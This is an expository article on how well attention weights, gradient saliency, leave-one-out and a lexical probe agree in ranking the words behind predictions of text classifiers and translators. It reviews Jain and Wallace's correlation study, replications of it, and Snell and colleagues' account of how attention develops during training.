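# Measuring agreement between attention, gradient saliency and lexical probes in text classifiers and translators

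## Three ways of scoring the words behind a prediction

Feature attribution scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it contributed to the output. In a text, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers usually display the scores as a heat map in which darker words contributed more. For a film review, a classifier returns only a label and a probability, and a translator returns only a sentence, so researchers have to calculate the scores separately. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists five families of methods for scoring single tokens, including deleting tokens, taking gradients and reading off attention weights.

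Different methods can pick out different words in the same sentence, so researchers have measured how far the methods agree and have argued over what agreement would prove. Much of the argument concerns attention, which lets a network weight some parts of its input more heavily than others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place the dispute in the years after the arrival of transformers, the many-layered attention networks behind today's language models. Researchers were visualising attention to look inside models, and critics questioned whether the weights explained much. The measurements that follow mainly compare the attention weight (α) with gradient saliency (Δ), which estimates how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a token, and the lexical probe (β), which tests how well the network could answer from one position alone.

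### A network with one attention layer

Most of the measurements come from small networks with a single attention layer. In the classifier, an embedding table turns each token into a vector. A BiLSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions, then produces a hidden state vector h_l for each position l. The hidden state at position 5 belongs to the fifth token, but it may also carry information from other tokens because the network processes the whole text.

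The attention layer computes a raw number a_l from each hidden state. In the classifier that Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, study, a_l = vᵀReLU(Q h_l), where v and Q are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A softmax converts the raw numbers into positive weights that add up to one:

α_l = exp(a_l) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

The network then averages the hidden states, each counted according to its weight, and the output layer turns the average into a prediction. With two classes this layer needs only a vector of weights W and the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a probability:

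p(positive) = σ(Wᵀ Σ_l α_l h_l) = σ(Σ_l α_l Wᵀh_l)

The lexical probe relies on the two forms being equal. They are equal because the layer is linear up to the sigmoid, so applying W to the average hidden state gives the same result as applying W to each hidden state and then averaging.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) used the same general plan, which remains in use. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) describes such a classifier for video game reviews and still credits the attention-weighted average with making the model easier to interpret.

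A translator has the same parts, but it repeats the last steps for every word it produces. At output step t, the decoder state s_t is a vector that reflects the words produced so far. The attention layer compares s_t with each hidden state h_l of the source sentence to get a score a_l = s_tᵀM h_l, where M is learned. A softmax again turns the scores into weights, so each output word has its own weights. The output layer N, a small network with one hidden layer, takes the weighted average c_t concatenated with s_t and returns a probability for every word in the output vocabulary: p_t = N([c_t, s_t]).

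Snell and colleagues treat classification as a special case of translation in which the output is a single word from a vocabulary of two, "positive" and "negative", so one set of definitions covers both tasks.

A model with one attention layer and one head makes it easier to score each word, because there is nothing to combine. A transformer has several heads in each of many layers, so anyone scoring words must decide how to combine them. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, point out that averaging over heads and taking the maximum can give very different explanations of the same prediction.

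### Attention weights

The attention weight α_l is the share of the weighted average that comes from position l. The network already computes it when making each prediction, so obtaining it takes no extra computation.

An attention weight applies to a word's hidden state, not to the word itself. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, object that attention reflects a single point in the computation, when the hidden states may already contain information from other inputs. A large weight at "film" could mean that the word mattered, or that its hidden state contained information about the next word.

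A second limitation of attention is that its weights don't depend on which word the network outputs next. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, consider two translations of one sentence that are identical up to some point, where the next word in each corresponds to a different source word. An explanation of which source word mattered should differ between the two, but the attention weights are the same because the network computes them before it selects the next word. The weights do depend on the earlier output words, through s_t, but those words are the same in both translations.

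### Gradient saliency and leave-one-out

A gradient records how fast the output changes as the input changes. For a token with embedding x_l and a model output f, such as the probability of one class, it is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, ∇_l f. Researchers reduce this vector to a single score in two main ways:

size: ‖∇_l f‖

gradient times input: ∇_l f · x_l

The size of the gradient, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never negative. The product of gradient and embedding has a sign, which shows, to a first approximation, whether the token raised the output (positive) or lowered it (negative). Suppose the gradient at some position is (3, −4). If the embedding there is (2, 1), the product is 2. If it is (1, 2), the product is −5, and if it is (4, 3), the product is zero. The size of the gradient is 5 in all three cases. Bastings and Filippova prefer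 to reserve "sensitivity" for the size and "saliency" for the product, because a model can be sensitive at a position even if the actual word there didn't contribute. Other authors call both saliency, so it helps to check which one a study computed.

Ding and colleagues derive the same product differently. They represent each word as a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, all zeros except for a single one, and take the derivative of the output with respect to that one. By the chain rule, this equals the gradient times the embedding. Jain and Wallace take the absolute value of the same derivative, so their gradient score is gradient times input with the sign removed. They also block the gradient from flowing through the attention layer, so the score measures how the prediction responds to a token while the attention weights stay fixed. Snell and colleagues estimate each word's influence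 with a gradient method that other researchers developed for building adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier fail. "Agreement with gradients" therefore refers to slightly different quantities in Jain and Wallace's paper and in Snell and colleagues' paper.

Saturation is a known problem for gradient scores. When a model fits its data almost perfectly, small changes to the input may barely move an output that is already close to 0 or 1, so the gradient at an important word can be near zero.

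Leave-one-out removes one token entirely, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Jain and Wallace measure the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. With two classes, this equals the size of the change in either class's probability. The distance is never negative, but Bastings and Filippova describe a signed form, the old score for a class minus the new one. The method needs one run of the model per token plus one for the full text. Its weakness is that a sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone can change the output.

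### The lexical probe

Snell and colleagues defined the lexical probe to measure how well a network can translate individual words. They skip the averaging step and give the output layer one hidden state by itself:

β_l = N([h_l, s_t]), read at the correct output word

This is the probability that the network would assign to the right answer if all the attention went to position l. In binary classification, with the label y equal to 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the linear output layer gives

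β_l = σ((2y − 1) Wᵀh_l)

where the factor 2y − 1 is 1 or −1 and makes the result refer to the correct class.

A probe in this field is usually a separate classifier trained on a model's hidden states to find out whether they encode, say, parts of speech, so the name "lexical probe" can mislead. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the difficulties of that practice. A powerful probe can memorise its training data, for instance, so that its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. The lexical probe avoids this problem because it has no parameters of its own. Among current methods, it is most similar to the logit lens, which applies a language model's output layer to hidden states from partway through the computation. Unlike the logit lens, which skips the later processing, the lexical probe skips the average over positions.

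Belinkov's other main criticism, that finding information in a hidden state does not show that the model uses it, applies to both. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the logit lens to transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. It treats a high reading as evidence about what a state represents, and separately tests whether the state has any effect by altering it.

Another limit, particular to β, is that it scores positions. Reading it as a score for the word at a position assumes that information about the word stays in that word's hidden state. Snell and colleagues built a case in which this assumption fails. Each input was a string of 40 symbols, and its class depended only on whether the symbol "1" appeared. Early in training, β was largest at the "1", but after long training with the attention weights held equal, it was largest at the final position, because the recurrent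 network had carried the information there. They compare the assumption to the treatment of friction in physics textbooks, an approximation that is useful without being literally true.

The other limit is that β scores each position separately. Snell and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, the first of them correct. Position 1 has raw scores (0, 0, 0) for the three answers, position 2 has (0, −10, 5) and position 3 has (0, 5, −10). The probe gives position 1 a third and the other two less than one per cent each, because each has a much higher raw score for a wrong answer. But the average of positions 2 and 3 is (0, −2.5, −2.5), which gives the correct answer a probability of about 86%. The best possible attention puts half its weight on each of these two positions and none on the one the probe ranks first. Snell and colleagues say such cases are rare in real data.

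### How the three scores are connected

With two classes and a linear output layer, α and β together determine the prediction. Snell and colleagues show that

p(correct) = σ(Σ_l α_l log(β_l / (1 − β_l)))

The quantity inside the sum is the log-odds of β, which is positive when β is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. β therefore sets the direction and strength of each position's contribution, which attention then scales. A position with β = 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it adds nothing however much attention it receives.

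Lopardo and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gradient in a related model, a one-layer attention classifier without a recurrent network, in which each position depends only on its own token. For a single head their result can be arranged as

∇_l f = α_l [u + (g_l − f) r]

Here f is the model's raw score for the text, and g_l is the score it would give if all the attention went to position l. The lexical probe computes g_l before applying the sigmoid. The vectors u and r come from the learned weights and the attention query and are the same for every token. The u term is the effect of changing what the token contributes to the average. The r term is the effect of changing how much attention the token receives, which matters only to the extent that g_l differs from f.

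The gradient therefore contains α as a factor and depends partly on the probe's raw score. Holding the attention weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace do, removes the r term, so every token's gradient is the same vector u multiplied by that token's attention weight. Ranking the tokens by gradient size then gives exactly the attention ranking, whatever the model has learned. This relation no longer holds in a BiLSTM, because each token influences the hidden states at other positions and its gradient combines all of these effects. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the link between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models.

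The scores also differ in form, which affects how one can compare them.

| Score | Range | Adds up to one over the tokens | Has a sign | Depends on the output word in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight α | 0 to 1 | yes | no | no |
| Gradient size | 0 upwards | no | no | yes, if there are more than two answers |
| Gradient times input | any number | no | yes | yes |
| Leave-one-out, by total variation | 0 to 1 | no | no | no |
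| Lexical probe β | 0 to 1 | no | no, though 0.5 is neutral with two classes | yes |

In the two-class case, switching from one class to the other reverses the sign of the gradient without changing its size, because the two probabilities add up to one. For the probe, the same switch replaces β with 1 − β, which reverses the ranking of the tokens. The probe also requires the correct label, so it cannot score unlabelled text.

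### Comparing two rankings

Scores with such different ranges are hard to compare number by number, so researchers often compare the order in which they place the tokens. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau (τ). It goes through every pair of tokens and checks whether both methods put the same one higher:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Rescaling a score has no effect on τ.

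Take an invented negative review of six words, "the film was a dull waste", with these scores:

| | the | film | was | a | dull | waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention α | .05 | .10 | .04 | .03 | .30 | .48 |
| Gradient saliency Δ (size) | .02 | .20 | .06 | .01 | .25 | .46 |
| Lexical probe β | .52 | .60 | .49 | .50 | .95 | .90 |

These values of α and β give the correct label, negative, a probability of about 0.88 under Snell and colleagues' formula. Equal attention to all six words would lower it to about 0.72.

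Six words make 15 pairs. Attention ranks "the" above "was" and saliency reverses them, but both order the other 14 pairs the same way, so τ = (14 − 1)/15 = 13/15, or about 0.87. Attention and the probe order two pairs differently, "dull" with "waste" and "was" with "a", so τ = 11/15 (0.73). Saliency and the probe differ on those two pairs and on "the" with "was", so τ = 9/15 (0.60).

Attention and saliency both rank "waste" first, while the probe ranks "dull" first. The count gives this disagreement the same weight as the one over "was" and "a", which no method rates highly.

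The choice of gradient score can matter as much as the choice of method. Suppose the gradient times input for "film" were −.20, with the other values as in the table. Ranking by signed value would move "film" from third place to last, and τ between attention and saliency would drop from 13/15 to 7/15. The probe's ranking also depends on the correct label. If the label for this review were "positive", β would become 1 − β for every word, and τ between attention and the probe would go from 11/15 to −11/15, even though the network had not changed. So when a model gets a text wrong, the probe tends to rank the words that led to the error near the bottom.

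### Faithfulness, plausibility and agreement

A high τ shows that two methods rank the tokens similarly, but not that either ranking is a good explanation. An explanation can be good in at least two senses, plausibility and faithfulness, and Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that researchers should define and evaluate them separately. They defined plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, in wording that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reproduces.

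An explanation can seem plausible to people without being faithful to the model, and the reverse. Imagine a classifier that has picked up an accidental pattern in its training data and calls any review negative if it contains the word "film". A heat map with "dull" and "waste" in dark red would look sensible to a person but be wrong about the model, while the correct map, with only "film" marked, would look broken. Bastings and Filippova think faithfulness is the concern of the model's developers, who want to understand and repair the model and have no reason to expect it to match human intuition. Sun reports a similar tension in real data. Explanations made of pairs of phrases rather than single tokens did best on most measures, but they showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and one common test of faithfulness.

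Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness, since one can ask people or compare the scores with words that annotators have marked. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so, as Sun notes, every test of faithfulness is a proxy. A common test deletes the highlighted words and checks whether the model's confidence falls, but, as with leave-one-out, the shortened text may be unnatural. Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since almost any method fails on some counter-example, and called for graded criteria instead.

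Agreement between methods involves no human judgement, so it cannot establish plausibility, and it would bear on faithfulness only if one of the two methods were already known to be faithful. Jain and Wallace, who compare attention with gradients and leave-one-out, say they do not regard those measures as ground truth. Two scores can also agree for reasons that have little to do with their quality, for example when the gradient contains the attention weight as a factor. Disagreement does not show that one of them is mistaken, because both can be true of the same network. In the six-word review, attention ranks "waste" first because that position supplies the largest share of the average, and the probe ranks "dull" first because that word's hidden state, taken alone, would give the right answer with the most confidence.

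## The case that attention fails a test of agreement

If attention weights disagree with another method, that might count against them as an explanation, although agreement cannot prove that they are a good one. Jain and Wallace based their 2019 argument on this reasoning. Someone who presents attention as a heat map usually implies that the darkest words were responsible for the prediction. If they were, altering those words should change the prediction more than altering the pale ones. Gradients and leave-one-out measure such changes, so attention weights that showed what the model used should rank the words much as these two methods do.

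If attention disagrees with one other method, that method could be wrong, since gradients can saturate and leave-one-out produces odd sentences. Jain and Wallace found that attention disagrees with both methods while the two agree with each other, which is harder to explain by flaws in those methods.

### Texts, models and scores

Jain and Wallace trained two-class classifiers on seven datasets. The shortest texts were single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) and tweets about drug reactions, and the longest were hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models for question answering, using CNN news articles and the artificial stories of the bAbI tasks, and for inference, using sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset.

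They compared two versions of the encoder, the part of the network that produces the hidden states. One was a BiLSTM. The other, the averaging encoder, passed each word's embedding separately through one small layer, so the hidden state at position 5 held information about only the fifth word. Both fed the same kind of attention layer and performed about equally well on the classification tasks.

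For each test text, Jain and Wallace computed τ between the attention weights and the gradient scores, and between the attention weights and the leave-one-out scores. They averaged τ over the texts in each class, so long and short reviews count equally.

They held the attention weights fixed when taking gradients to measure how much the output would change if a word changed slightly while its attention weight stayed at the value shown in a heat map. The score therefore ignores any influence a word has by redirecting attention. They got similar results with leave-one-out, which doesn't have this limitation because the model recomputes its attention after a word is removed.

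The table gives the mean τ, as a range where the classes or tasks differ.

| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | .38–.40 | .33–.34 | .69 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 20 | .45 | .29–.40 | .71 |
| AG News (business or world) | 36 | .35–.42 | .32–.35 | .75–.77 |
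| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | .08–.13 | .05–.14 | .65–.66 |
| IMDB film reviews | 179 | .37 | .30–.31 | .65–.66 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 1,858 | .38–.47 | .38–.44 | .68 |
| Discharge summaries, anaemia | 2,188 | .42–.43 | .42–.44 | .81 |
| SNLI | 14 | .36–.42 | .43–.44 | .53–.59 |
| bAbI, three tasks | 8, 67 and 421 | .17–.30 | .11–.31 | .66–.84 |
| CNN | 761 | .20 | .16 | .48 |

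If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means that two methods put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with an expected 50% for unrelated rankings. A τ of 0.10 corresponds to 55%, and 0.81 to about 90%. So attention in the BiLSTM was only loosely related to the other scores. Agreement also varied more among short texts. On SST the standard deviation was about 0.2, so some sentences had a τ near 0.6 and others near 0.2, while most IMDB reviews were close to 0.37. The correlation was statistically significant for nearly every IMDB review but only about 59% of SST sentences, largely because longer texts have more words to compare.

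### Whether noise explains the low agreement

Most words in a long review hardly affect its classification, and their order in any ranking may be close to arbitrary. Kendall's tau still counts them, so it could be low even if attention and gradients agreed on the words that mattered. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this weakness and made two comparisons to address it.

Average agreement between gradients and leave-one-out was over 0.2 higher than between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than between attention and gradients. Noise from irrelevant words should have lowered all three figures alike. Agreement between attention and leave-one-out was also about 0.375 higher with the averaging encoder than with the BiLSTM, although the texts contained the same irrelevant words.

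Later work supports the first comparison, at least for classifying single texts. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attention with five newer methods. Four of these use gradients or resemble methods that do, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence. The fifth, LIME, uses no gradients. It masks words at random and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For a BiLSTM on IMDB, LIME's agreement with the other four was 0.56 to 0.65, while attention's agreement with the five was 0.20 to 0.25. On SST the figures were 0.44 to 0.50 for LIME and 0.11 to 0.14 for attention.

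On SNLI the gap vanished. Attention agreed with the five methods at 0.22 to 0.32, and LIME agreed with the other four at 0.16 to 0.27. SNLI was also the one dataset on which Jain and Wallace found that leave-one-out agreed with gradients no better than with attention. With sentence pairs of this kind, low agreement doesn't single attention out. (In a transformer, Neely and colleagues found low agreement between nearly all the methods.)

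Even where the gap is real, it may come from how the methods rank unimportant words. Gradients and leave-one-out both estimate how the output responds to a change in the input, so they may agree on which of two unimportant words matters less. Attention could order those words differently and still rank the same few words highest. The first comparison rules out noise that affects every pair of methods equally, but not this possibility.

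The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because in the averaging encoder the three scores are tied together by arithmetic. As before, f is the model's raw score for the text and g_t is the score with all the attention on word t. Each hidden state depends on one word only, so for a two-class model the definitions give

gradient score of word t ∝ α_t |g_t|

change in f when word t is removed = α_t / (1 − α_t) × (f − g_t)

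The first line leaves out the constant terms in the layers. The second follows because deleting a word does not change the other hidden states and only rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. Both scores contain α_t as a factor. Suppose two unimportant words have attention weights of 0.02 and 0.01. Removing the first will change the raw score more, unless the second word's g_t is about twice as far from f. Arbitrary differences between small attention weights therefore carry over into the other two scores and raise τ.

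The averaging encoder should therefore show high agreement whether or not noise lowers τ in the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace expected a closer match in such a simple model. The contrast still helps locate the problem, because the BiLSTM, unlike the averaging encoder, passes information between words.

### Hidden states that mix words

Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's hidden states mix information from many words, so a heat map is misleading when it assigns each weight to a single word.

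Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured this mixing on three of the same datasets. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each word influenced each hidden state, then calculated how evenly that influence was spread, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has an equal share). For a BiLSTM, the averages were 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. These values show that many words contribute to a hidden state, but not whether the word at that state's position still contributes most.

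They also computed the agreement between attention and gradients taken at the hidden states and at the words. τ was 0.77 for hidden states and 0.36 for words on IMDB, 0.78 and 0.24 on 20 Newsgroups, and 0.80 and 0.25 on SST. The high values are weak evidence for attention, since the gradient at a hidden state contains the attention weight as a factor. The drop is more informative, because the model, texts and attention weights are the same in both cases, and most of the agreement is still lost in the step from hidden states back to words.

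In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out that a classifier trained only to label whole texts has no incentive to keep information about each word at that word's position. They tried several remedies, including a penalty on the distance between a hidden state and the embedding of its word, and an extra training task of guessing masked words. They conclude that such changes can make attention a credible explanation of a recurrent model.

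Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the hidden states within a text are by averaging the cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all. The average equals 1 when all the states point in the same direction. In ordinary LSTMs it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for random vectors. When they trained models with a penalty on this similarity, the IMDB average fell to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Across their experiments, attention also agreed better with gradient-based scores. This supports Jain and Wallace's hypothesis more strongly than a correlation would, because the researchers altered the hidden states and agreement rose.

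### Replications

Several groups have repeated the correlation experiment. The table compares their results for BiLSTMs.

| Study | Attention compared with | SST | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace | gradient times input, unsigned | .38–.40 | .37 | .08–.13 |
| Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance* | the same | .19–.28 | .24–.32 | not tested |
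| Meister and colleagues | gradient size | .25 | .36 | .24 |
| Neely and colleagues | five newer methods | .11–.14 | .20–.25 | not tested |

Neely and Schouten wrote new code for the experiment and got lower values than the originals. No group found strong agreement on SST or IMDB. The very low figure for 20 Newsgroups is less well supported, because Meister and colleagues obtained 0.24 with a different gradient score and the test set has only 334 texts.

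*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) extended the experiment to hospital records averaging about 2,600 to 3,900 tokens. The models predicted outcomes such as death within a year or readmission within 30 days. Agreement between attention and gradients was similar to the earlier results, at 0.24 to 0.49 in the BiLSTM and 0.55 to 0.89 in the averaging encoder.

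### Models that may not need their attention

In a second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of a trained model. They shuffled the weights at random, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within a small margin. Both changes often had little effect on the output. For one negative film review, the model output 0.01 whether attention was concentrated on "waste" or "was".

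Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a trained model might not produce weights that were chosen freely for each text. They did not dispute the correlation results, which they called "convincing". Another of their objections does affect those results, because they found that some classifiers performed almost as well when retrained with equal weights on every position. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. If a model does as well without learned attention, there is little reason to expect its attention weights to explain anything.

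This is a good reason to discount the 20 Newsgroups result, but it doesn't explain the general pattern. Attention mattered just as little on AG News, yet τ was 0.35 to 0.42, among the higher values. On the diabetes summaries, where equal weights cut the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706, τ was hardly any higher. Jain and colleagues also found in the clinical study that attention improved their LSTMs considerably, but agreement stayed low.

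Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) make a broader version of the objection in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. They argue that when the input is a single text, attention works as a gate that scales each hidden state according to its own content, whereas with two texts, the weights on one depend on the other. In their models, training with equal weights lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less on single-text tasks, but from 75.7% to 33.9% on SNLI, which is roughly chance for three classes. The size of the SNLI drop is partly due to the models' design, because the second sentence can affect the output only through the attention weights.

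Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM did not show higher correlations on such tasks, where attention ought to be at its best. Its τ was 0.36 to 0.42 on SNLI, about the same as on SST, and only 0.17 to 0.30 on the bAbI tasks, where equal weights lowered the score of Vashishth and colleagues' model by over 40 points. Gating may help explain why shuffled weights do so little harm in classification, but it does not explain the low correlations.

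### Limits that Jain and Wallace conceded

Jain and Wallace deny that gradients and leave-one-out are ground truth. They also admit that nobody has established how high τ should be before attention counts as a reliable explanation, and they call the matter subjective. The averaging encoder cannot supply a threshold because agreement is built into it. The agreement between gradients and leave-one-out is a fairer standard, but it varies by task, and attention already meets it on SNLI.

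Jain and Wallace also allow that attention might agree with the other measures only on the top few words, but they say it would be hard to decide how many words to count. Neely and Schouten used a form of attention that sets many weights to exactly zero, and counted only the words with weights above zero. With additive attention, the type in Jain and Wallace's main results, mean agreement with gradients rose to between 0.72 and 0.83 on SST and IMDB, though it varied widely from text to text. With another common type, scaled dot-product attention, it was 0.48 to 0.65 on IMDB and only 0.03 to 0.26 on SST. Counting fewer words was not enough by itself, since agreement was only 0.31 to 0.42 when they kept ordinary additive attention and counted a similar number of top words. The concession was therefore reasonable, but the high values come from a kind of attention that Jain and Wallace had not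 tested.

Jain and Wallace did not study translation, reasoning that people care more about explanations in tasks such as classification. But translation models rely on attention much more heavily than single-text classifiers do. When Vashishth and colleagues trained an English–German translation model with equal attention weights, its score on one dataset fell from 31.3 to 20.9.

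## The case that the methods agree on the top word because of how models learn

Jain and Wallace found positive but weak correlations between attention weights and gradients in trained networks, even though training rewards a classifier only for correct labels and does not directly encourage large attention weights at words with large gradients. Snell and colleagues studied how attention develops during training, and their theory gives a reason to expect some agreement between attention and gradients.

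Snell and colleagues attribute the correlation to the associations between words and outputs that the network learns early in training. At the start, the attention weights are nearly equal, and the network learns which input words go with which outputs, such as "waste" with the label "negative". Attention then shifts to those words because this lowers the loss, the quantity that training minimises. On this view, attention and saliency both tend to be highest for words that predict the output, and the lexical probe β measures how well the network has learned those words.

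### Early learning and word counts

For the early stage, Snell and colleagues analyse a simplified network that ignores word order. It weights all input words equally, uses each word's embedding in place of a hidden state, and has a single linear output layer:

p = softmax((1/L) Σ_l W e_l)

Here L is the number of input words, e_l is the embedding of the word at position l, and W has one row W_o for each output word o. The product W_o · e_i is the raw score that input word i gives to output word o.

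Before training, the embeddings and W contain random numbers. If the vectors have many entries, each has a length close to 1 and any two are almost perpendicular. All the raw scores are then near zero, so each of the K output words has a probability of about 1/K.

Now take a training pair in which i is one of the L input words and o is an output word. Gradient descent moves e_i towards W_o and away from the average row of W, by an amount proportional to 1/L. The raw score for o changes in proportion to (1/L)(1 − 1/K), and the raw score for every other output word in proportion to −(1/L)(1/K). The change in W adds the same amounts again. Summing over the training data gives

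initial rate of change of W_o · e_i = 2 (C_io − average of C_io′ over all output words o′)

where C is a table of counts. Each time i and o occur in the same training pair, C_io grows by 1/L.

With two classes, the rate for "negative" is the word's count with negative texts minus its count with positive ones. Suppose every review has 100 words, and "waste" occurs once in each of 30 negative reviews and 2 positive ones. Dividing by review length gives counts of 0.30 and 0.02, so the word's raw score for "negative" initially rises at a rate of 0.28. If "film" occurs once in each of 500 negative and 500 positive reviews, its counts cancel and its score does not change.

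The same table appears in IBM Model 1, a statistical translation method from 1993. It estimates the probability that i translates to o by dividing C_io by the total of row i, then uses these probabilities to work out which input word accounts for each output word. The full method repeats the counting with improved weights until the estimates settle, so only its first pass resembles early network training.

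IBM Model 1 and the simplified network also treat rare words differently. A word that occurs in two negative reviews and nowhere else gets a translation probability of 1 from IBM Model 1, higher than the 0.94 for "waste". In the simplified network, its score rises at a rate of only 0.02. Early in training, scores therefore rise fastest for words that are common and occur mostly in one class.

### How attention follows

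The formula from the two-class network shows why attention should move next. Let b_l be the log-odds of β at position l, and let S be the average of these values weighted by attention. The probability of the correct label is p = σ(S). If training could adjust each raw attention number a_l freely, gradient descent would change it in proportion to

α_l (1 − p)(b_l − S)

Attention rises on words whose log-odds are above the current average and falls on words whose log-odds are below it. In the invented six-word review, equal attention gives an average of 0.93. The log-odds are 2.94 for "dull" and 2.20 for "waste", so attention rises on both. It falls on the other four words, including "film", although the probe for "film" (0.60) also favours the correct label.

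The expression also explains why the network learns some words before its attention changes much. At the start, all the log-odds are close to zero, so b_l − S is too, and attention receives almost no training signal.

### Agreement on the top word

Attention usually concentrates on a few positions, so Snell and colleagues measure agreement on the highest-scoring one. For two scores u and v over a text of L tokens, let m be the position where u is largest. Then

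𝒜(u, v) = 1 if fewer than 0.05 × L positions have a higher v than position m, and 0 otherwise

They average this over texts in classification and over output words in translation. In a text of 20 tokens or fewer, both scores must have the same top word. In a review of 178 tokens, the median for their IMDB validation set, the top word of u need only be among the top nine of v.

The measure is not symmetric. In a 40-token text, 𝒜(u, v) is 1 only if the top word of u ranks first or second in v. Suppose the word with the most attention ranks second by the probe, and the probe's top word ranks tenth by attention. Then 𝒜(α, β) is 1 and 𝒜(β, α) is 0.

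Snell and colleagues compute the lexical probe in three networks. Plain β comes from the normally trained network that also supplies α. β^uf comes from a second network of the same design, trained with its attention weights fixed at equal values, and β^px comes from the simplified network that ignores word order. A high 𝒜(α, β) could arise because attention shaped what the rest of the network learned. That cannot explain a high 𝒜(α, β^uf), because the network behind β^uf never learned attention.

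The table gives their results as percentages. Δ is a gradient-based estimate of each word's influence. The last column is the random baseline.

| Dataset | 𝒜(α, β^uf) | 𝒜(Δ, β^uf) | 𝒜(α, β) | 𝒜(β^uf, β^px) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 53 | 62 | 60 | 82 | 5 |
| Yelp reviews | 18 | 59 | 35 | 75 | 6 |
| Amazon reviews | 52 | 50 | 62 | 77 | 6 |
| AG News | 39 | 43 | 48 | 55 | 6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 65 | 65 | 63 | 41 | 5 |
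| SST | 20 | 22 | 25 | 34 | 8 |
| Multi30k, English–German | 31 | 27 | 49 | 34 | 7 |
| IWSLT14, German–English | 36 | 28 | 55 | 39 | 7 |
| News, Italian–Portuguese | 29 | 25 | 52 | 39 | 6 |
| News, English–Dutch | 36 | 29 | 60 | 42 | 6 |
| News, English–Portuguese | 36 | 30 | 65 | 37 | 6 |

Every figure is well above chance, although the same scores agree much less when measured by Kendall's tau. In about half of the IMDB reviews, the word with the most attention was among the top 5% of words for a network that had never learned attention. This happened in only a fifth of the SST sentences, but most SST sentences are so short that the top words had to match exactly.

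In translation, attention agreed much better with the probe of its own network than with β^uf, so what a network learns under equal attention only partly explains its final attention. The link between β^uf and word counts also varies by dataset. On IMDB, β^uf and the bag-of-words probe β^px agreed 82% of the time, so the network's word knowledge resembled a list of keywords. On 20 Newsgroups, attention matched β^uf more often than on any other dataset, but β^uf matched β^px only 41% of the time.

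Snell and colleagues left one classification dataset, of spam text messages, out of their tables. They report that on it, two copies of the model trained from different random starts produced attention weights that hardly correlated. The low correlation may be due to the very short texts and the training set of only 3,500 examples, but the theory evidently does not determine the outcome for every dataset.

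### Tasks with uninformative word counts

A better test of the theory is to make the word counts uninformative and see whether attention still develops. Snell and colleagues trained a translator to copy its input, using only reorderings of the same 40 symbols. Each input symbol then occurs with each output symbol in every training pair, so all the entries in the count table are equal. A network with attention can easily represent the solution, since each output symbol only has to copy one input symbol. Yet across 20 random starts, the network learned slowly and sometimes failed.

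In a control version, each input was a random selection of 40 symbols from a set of 60. A symbol in the input always appeared in the output too, while any other given symbol appeared there only about two-thirds of the time. The right match could now be identified from co-occurrence counts, and the network learned the task from every random start.

| Task | What the counts reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
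| Copy 40 symbols drawn from 60 | which symbol matches which | always learned |
| Copy a reordering of the same 40 symbols | nothing | slow, sometimes failed |
| Copy a reordering of one of two separate sets of 40 | only which set | slow, sometimes failed |
| Rearrange 40 symbols drawn from 60 by one fixed rule | which symbol matches which | always failed |

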